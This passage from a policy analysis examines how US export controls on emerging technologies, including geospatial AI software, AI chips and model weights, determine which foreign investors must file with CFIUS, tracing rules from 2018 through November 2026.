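The $17 billion figure covers foreign investment in general, including from US allies, so it does not show how much investment CFIUS missed. A complete list would not have changed CFIUS's power over controlling stakes or purely passive ones. Some start-ups' technologies may also have counted as critical for other reasons, such as encryption in their software. Under the license test in force from October 2020, the minimum control on an AI technology would have required few filings from investors in allied countries.

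One of Rafaelof's examples shows that CFIUS could act without a list. In May 2020, it stopped the California company Ekso Bionics from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors. Ekso makes exoskeletons, robotic suits worn for medical or safety purposes, and US agencies were concerned that the suits might have military uses. Robotics was one of the 14 categories in the 2018 notice, but BIS had not controlled it as an emerging technology.

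CFIUS can stop a deal only if it has jurisdiction over it, so the Ekso case doesn't settle the question. CFIUS generally had no jurisdiction over a small Chinese stake in an AI start-up that had no listed technology, even if the investor took a board seat. The missing controls mattered most for deals like this. Their number is hard to know because the investors had no reason to tell CFIUS about them.

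Rafaelof was therefore right that CFIUS was hampered, but only for this group of deals and for filings that an added control would have made mandatory. Her charge that Commerce failed to carry out the law is harder to assess. The law set no deadline for identifying technologies and did not require the finished list she was waiting for. But it did require a regular process, and by 2021 Commerce had done little on a task that Congress considered urgent.

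### The case for going slowly

The Internet Association had warned BIS against "a fast result at the expense of a good result". It cited US controls on commercial satellites in the late 1990s as evidence that controlling widely available products alone can damage US leadership. Hirschhorn advised waiting until the military applications of a technology start to become clear. He told the senators that "it is those applications that we should control", if possible together with other countries. If the United States alone controlled a technology too tightly, research and eventually production would probably move abroad.

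Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown researcher who was also affiliated with CSET, told the same hearing that government attempts to control exports of computer code are usually futile. He thought controls on hardware, probably on the machines that make AI chips, were more likely to work.

This seems right for most of the AI techniques in the 2018 notice. A license requirement for neural networks in general would have affected many ordinary products and their developers, and Chinese researchers already had the published methods. The argument is weaker for specific military applications that other countries do not have, which even Hirschhorn wanted to control. It is also weaker for investment review, because a Chinese investor with a board seat may learn unpublished details about a product even if the underlying method is public.

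Concern about BIS's pace has continued since BIS changed its terms. In a 2024 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee warned of a "narrowing window" for using export controls to steer the development of emerging technologies away from China. In June 2025, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, noted concern about how quickly BIS could identify and control emerging and foundational technologies, and said some members of Congress had questions about BIS's resources. Cremean (2026) argues that economic considerations restrain ECRA's focus on these technologies. Congress intended that restraint, since it told the agencies to consider the effect on US development.

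In June 2026, Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a bill to increase BIS's funding and create new technical advisory committees for fields including chips, AI and robotics. Committee members would serve for three years and sign non-disclosure agreements, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). More money could help with the staffing problem Hirschhorn described, but the new committees will help only if they start work sooner than the one ECRA revived in 2018.

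## What has been controlled since 2018, and where AI stands

By December 2026, BIS had tied 47 items to section 1758. It added 46 of them in line with agreements in two multilateral regimes, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods). The other item was AI software for analyzing geospatial imagery, and its control expired in January 2023.

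The table draws on the web page of BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* and adds a September 2024 rule that cites section 1758 but does not appear on that page. The last column only roughly matches the 2018 notice.

| Date | Item | ECCN | Had a regime agreed to it first? | Category in the 2018 notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Five items, including post-quantum cryptography and air-launch platforms for spacecraft | 3A001, 3D005, 5A002, 6A001, 9A004 | Yes, Wassenaar | Mostly none |
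| January 2020 | Software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery | 0D521 (expired) | No | AI |
| June 2020 | 24 precursor chemicals | 1C350 | Yes, Australia Group | None |
| June 2020 | Single-use biological cultivation chambers | 2B352 | Yes, Australia Group | Biotechnology |
| October 2020 | Six items, including software for chip lithography and tools for extracting data from locked devices | 2B001, 3D003, 3E004, 5A004, 5D001, 9A515 | Yes, Wassenaar | 3D printing (one machine-tool entry) |
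| October 2021 | Software for machines that assemble DNA | 2D352 | Yes, Australia Group | Biotechnology |
| August 2022 | Design software for chips with "gate-all-around" transistors | 3D006 | Yes, Wassenaar | Microprocessors |
| August 2022 | Gallium oxide and diamond substrates for semiconductors | 3C001 | Yes, Wassenaar | Advanced materials |
| August 2022 | Pressure gain combustion technology for engines | 9E003 | Yes, Wassenaar | None |
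| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | 1C351 | Yes, Australia Group | Biotechnology |
| September 2024 | Quantum computers, and some chip and aerospace technology | 4A906, 3E905 and others | No, but several allies had similar controls | Quantum technology, microprocessors |
| December 2024 | Automated peptide synthesizers | 2B352 | Yes, Australia Group | Biotechnology |

BIS has updated the page since August 2026, but the newest control on it dates from December 2024.

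### Why the new class has changed little for CFIUS

The total of 47 makes the program look larger than it is, because 31 of the items come from the Australia Group, and 24 of those are precursor chemicals that BIS added in a single rule. Few of the items come from the fields that worried Congress in 2018. None is a robot, and the control on the only AI item has expired.

Outsiders could not always tell which controls counted as covering "emerging" technologies. Williams Mullen's *Developments in Export Controls on "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies* described the June 2020 items as the first "emerging" technologies BIS had identified, but BIS's current list begins a year earlier.

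New controls extend the duty to file with CFIUS. Kaniecki and Young (2022), in *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies*, pointed out that the August 2022 rule could require filings for investments in companies that make or develop the listed items. But this did not depend on section 1758. BIS controls the 46 agreed items for national security or chemical and biological weapons reasons, and it controlled the geospatial software for regional stability. CFIUS's older definition already covered items controlled for those reasons. So far, the class that FIRRMA added has not covered any item on BIS's list that the older classes would have missed.

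Linklaters noted that BIS could probably have adopted some of these controls without Section 1758, but that the section sometimes helped BIS fill gaps in the regimes or move faster.

The best example is peptide synthesizers, machines that build chains of amino acids called peptides, some of which are toxins. BIS's *Commerce Furthers Work to Identify Emerging Technologies with National Security Implications* (2022) announced a request for comments in September 2022, and BIS received five. A common worry was that if the United States acted alone, customers would buy the machines in Europe.

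One commenter said that peptide synthesizers, which link amino acids into chains, could not make most toxins. BIS agreed in *Section 1758 Technology Export Controls on Instruments for the Automated Chemical Synthesis* (2023) that the machines could make only the shorter toxins, such as conotoxins, which have 10 to 100 amino acids. Protein toxins on the control list average about 300 amino acids. But BIS thought that existing machines could make enough of the shorter toxins to cause illness and death. It proposed to control machines that could build chains of more than 75 amino acids and produce 100 milligrams at 75% purity in one run.

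BIS reserved the right to act alone but did not use it. Australia Group members agreed to a control in 2024, and BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) put it into force on December 23. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chembio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024), the final version covers automated peptide synthesizers that can work at a scale of one millimole or more, with no test of chain length. BIS had called the machines a section 1758 technology 20 months earlier, but producing them did not make a company a critical-technology business until the final rule.

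The Wassenaar route has become harder. The items BIS added in August 2022 came from a Wassenaar meeting in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, which is probably part of why BIS's list has no later Wassenaar items.

For quantum computers, the United States instead acted with a smaller group of countries. The rule, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), is dated September 6, 2024. BIS acknowledged that the relevant regime did not yet control the items, and cited the part of section 1758 that directs the United States to seek their addition. BIS controls the items for regional stability, among other reasons, which is enough to make them critical, so their absence from BIS's own list makes no difference to investors.

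### Software that analyzes geospatial imagery

The first AI control was very narrow. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) applied to software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to recognize images. The software had to be specially designed for analyzing geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of measured points that map a surface in three dimensions). It also had to do all of the following:

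- let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface;
- standardize the scale, color and rotation of those examples;
- train the network to detect the object;
- use the trained network to find the object in other images.

The entry therefore did not cover image-recognition software for medical scans or photo albums. BIS required a license to export covered software to any country except Canada. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021), the government thought the covered software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

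BIS now counts this as a section 1758 control, the only one that the United States imposed alone. But BIS used an older mechanism, the class of temporary entries it had created in 2012, which last a year unless BIS extends them. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) explained that the software would become EAR99 if BIS neither extended the entry nor moved the software to a permanent one.

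BIS extended the entry twice, in January 2021 and January 2022. The United States also asked the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the control but could not get consensus, and the entry expired in January 2023. Section 1758 would have allowed the United States to keep the control without that consensus.

While the entry was in force, even a German investor who took a board seat at a US developer of this software might have had to file with CFIUS, because exports to Germany needed a license. Developing the software no longer makes a company a critical-technology business. Lists of critical technologies from before 2023, including the one by Linklaters, are out of date on this point.

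### AI chips

BIS controlled AI chips under its general powers rather than section 1758, even though the 2018 notice had listed AI chipsets as an example. The chips count as critical technologies for CFIUS because BIS controls them for regional stability reasons.

According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS imposed the first controls in October 2022 because it had concluded that China could use advanced chips to modernize its military, design and test weapons, and monitor its citizens. The controls covered the chips and some of the equipment for making them. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need for training and running large models.

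The upper tier of the chip entry, 3A090.a, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it meets either of these tests:

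- its TPP is at least 4,800;
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92.

Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density test, a designer could split a powerful chip into several smaller ones that each stayed below a TPP of 4,800. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain chips from either tier.

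The technical description decides whether a chip is critical, but an investor's duty to file also depends on the countries for which BIS requires a license. Those have changed several times for the upper tier:

| Rule | Where exporters need a license |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | China, and certain companies on a government watchlist |
| October 2023 | Countries that raise national security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo, apart from some close partners; also companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
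| January 2025 | Every country (never enforced) |
| November 2026 | The 2023 destinations, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |

BIS added Saudi Arabia and other countries in October 2023. Since then, a private Saudi investor who takes a board seat at a US designer of these chips has generally had to file, even though neither the chips nor CFIUS's regulations had to change.

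The table does not show how likely BIS is to grant a license. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau.

### The November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule added five countries to the license requirement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can extend the requirement to any other country that the Secretary of Commerce designates after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. A designation could create a filing duty for that country's investors.

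Much of the rule deals with remote access. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy controlled chips could therefore rent time on them in another country.

Exporters now need a license if they know chips will go to a data center that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 2,400 A100s. Morrison Foerster notes that networked data centers can count as one, so spreading the chips over several sites may not avoid the limit. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores, does not need a license. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a license.

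This part of the rule matters less for CFIUS because it depends on how a data center uses the chips. The list of countries more directly affects who must file.

The rule also shows how closely export controls and foreign investment review have become linked. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, therefore helped write an export rule that determines which investors must file.

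Under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", so searching it for "artificial intelligence" may miss most of what it covers. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is the same kind of chip that earlier rules called an AI chip, and a system does not have to be smarter than people to count as SI.

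### Model weights

For 22 months, the control list also covered AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), the total included operations used for later training, such as fine-tuning, but not for collecting and preparing data.

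BIS chose to control weights because a model's design and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while training new weights can be much harder. Thieves could also copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. The threshold of 10^26 operations largely answered Matheny's earlier objection that weights would be impractical to describe in law, but it did not make them harder to copy.

The entry did not cover models with published weights. It also did not stop foreign customers from using a controlled model over the internet, as long as they did not receive its weights.

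BIS controlled the weights for regional stability reasons in every destination, and for anti-terrorism reasons in a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. The regional stability control made the weights a critical technology for CFIUS. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the control on weights. The entry stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule deleted it.

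In the meantime, foreign investors in the largest AI developers faced the same uncertainty as the British chip investor in the worked example. The AI Diffusion Rule had a license exception for the United Kingdom and 17 other partners, but that exception was not one of the three that count for CFIUS, so filing was the safer choice.

Since November 19, 2026, unpublished weights that match no other entry have been EAR99. As in the earlier language-model example, the weights alone now neither require a filing for an investment in their developer nor give CFIUS power over a small stake.

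The treatment of deals signed before the deletion is less clear. Parties usually judge whether an item is critical by its status on the day they sign. If they signed in October 2026 and planned to close in December, the weights were still on the list at signing, but exporting them no longer needed a license by closing. The signing-date rule was meant to protect parties from new controls, and it works less well when BIS removes one.

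As a result, a US company that designs advanced AI chips is a critical-technology business, but a company that uses them to train a leading model may not be. This distinction is easier to defend for export controls than for investment review. Officials can track chips more easily than copies of a file, but a foreign investor with a board seat can get access to unpublished training methods.

### Other government definitions that CFIUS does not use

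The White House publishes a list of "critical and emerging technologies", which is easy to confuse with CFIUS's definition because of its name. The latest version, in the National Security Science and Technology Strategy of August 2026, has 14 broad fields, including biotechnology, semiconductors, space technologies, and "super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". BIS reproduces the list on the same page as its section 1758 controls. The 2018 notice also had 14 categories, but they were different. For example, it had no heading for nuclear energy, which is on the White House list.

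The White House list may influence which technologies officials study, but it does not control exports or make anything critical for CFIUS.

While CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States, the Treasury also runs an outbound program that restricts certain US investments in Chinese technology companies. Its first rules took effect in January 2025 and define AI by intended use and by the computing power used in training. They prohibit covered US investments in developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury if the prohibition does not apply but the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations.

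In October 2026, the Treasury proposed new outbound investment rules that also define AI by their own tests rather than by the Commerce Control List. A model can therefore be advanced enough to restrict US investment in its Chinese developer, even though a similar model from a US company is not a critical technology for CFIUS.
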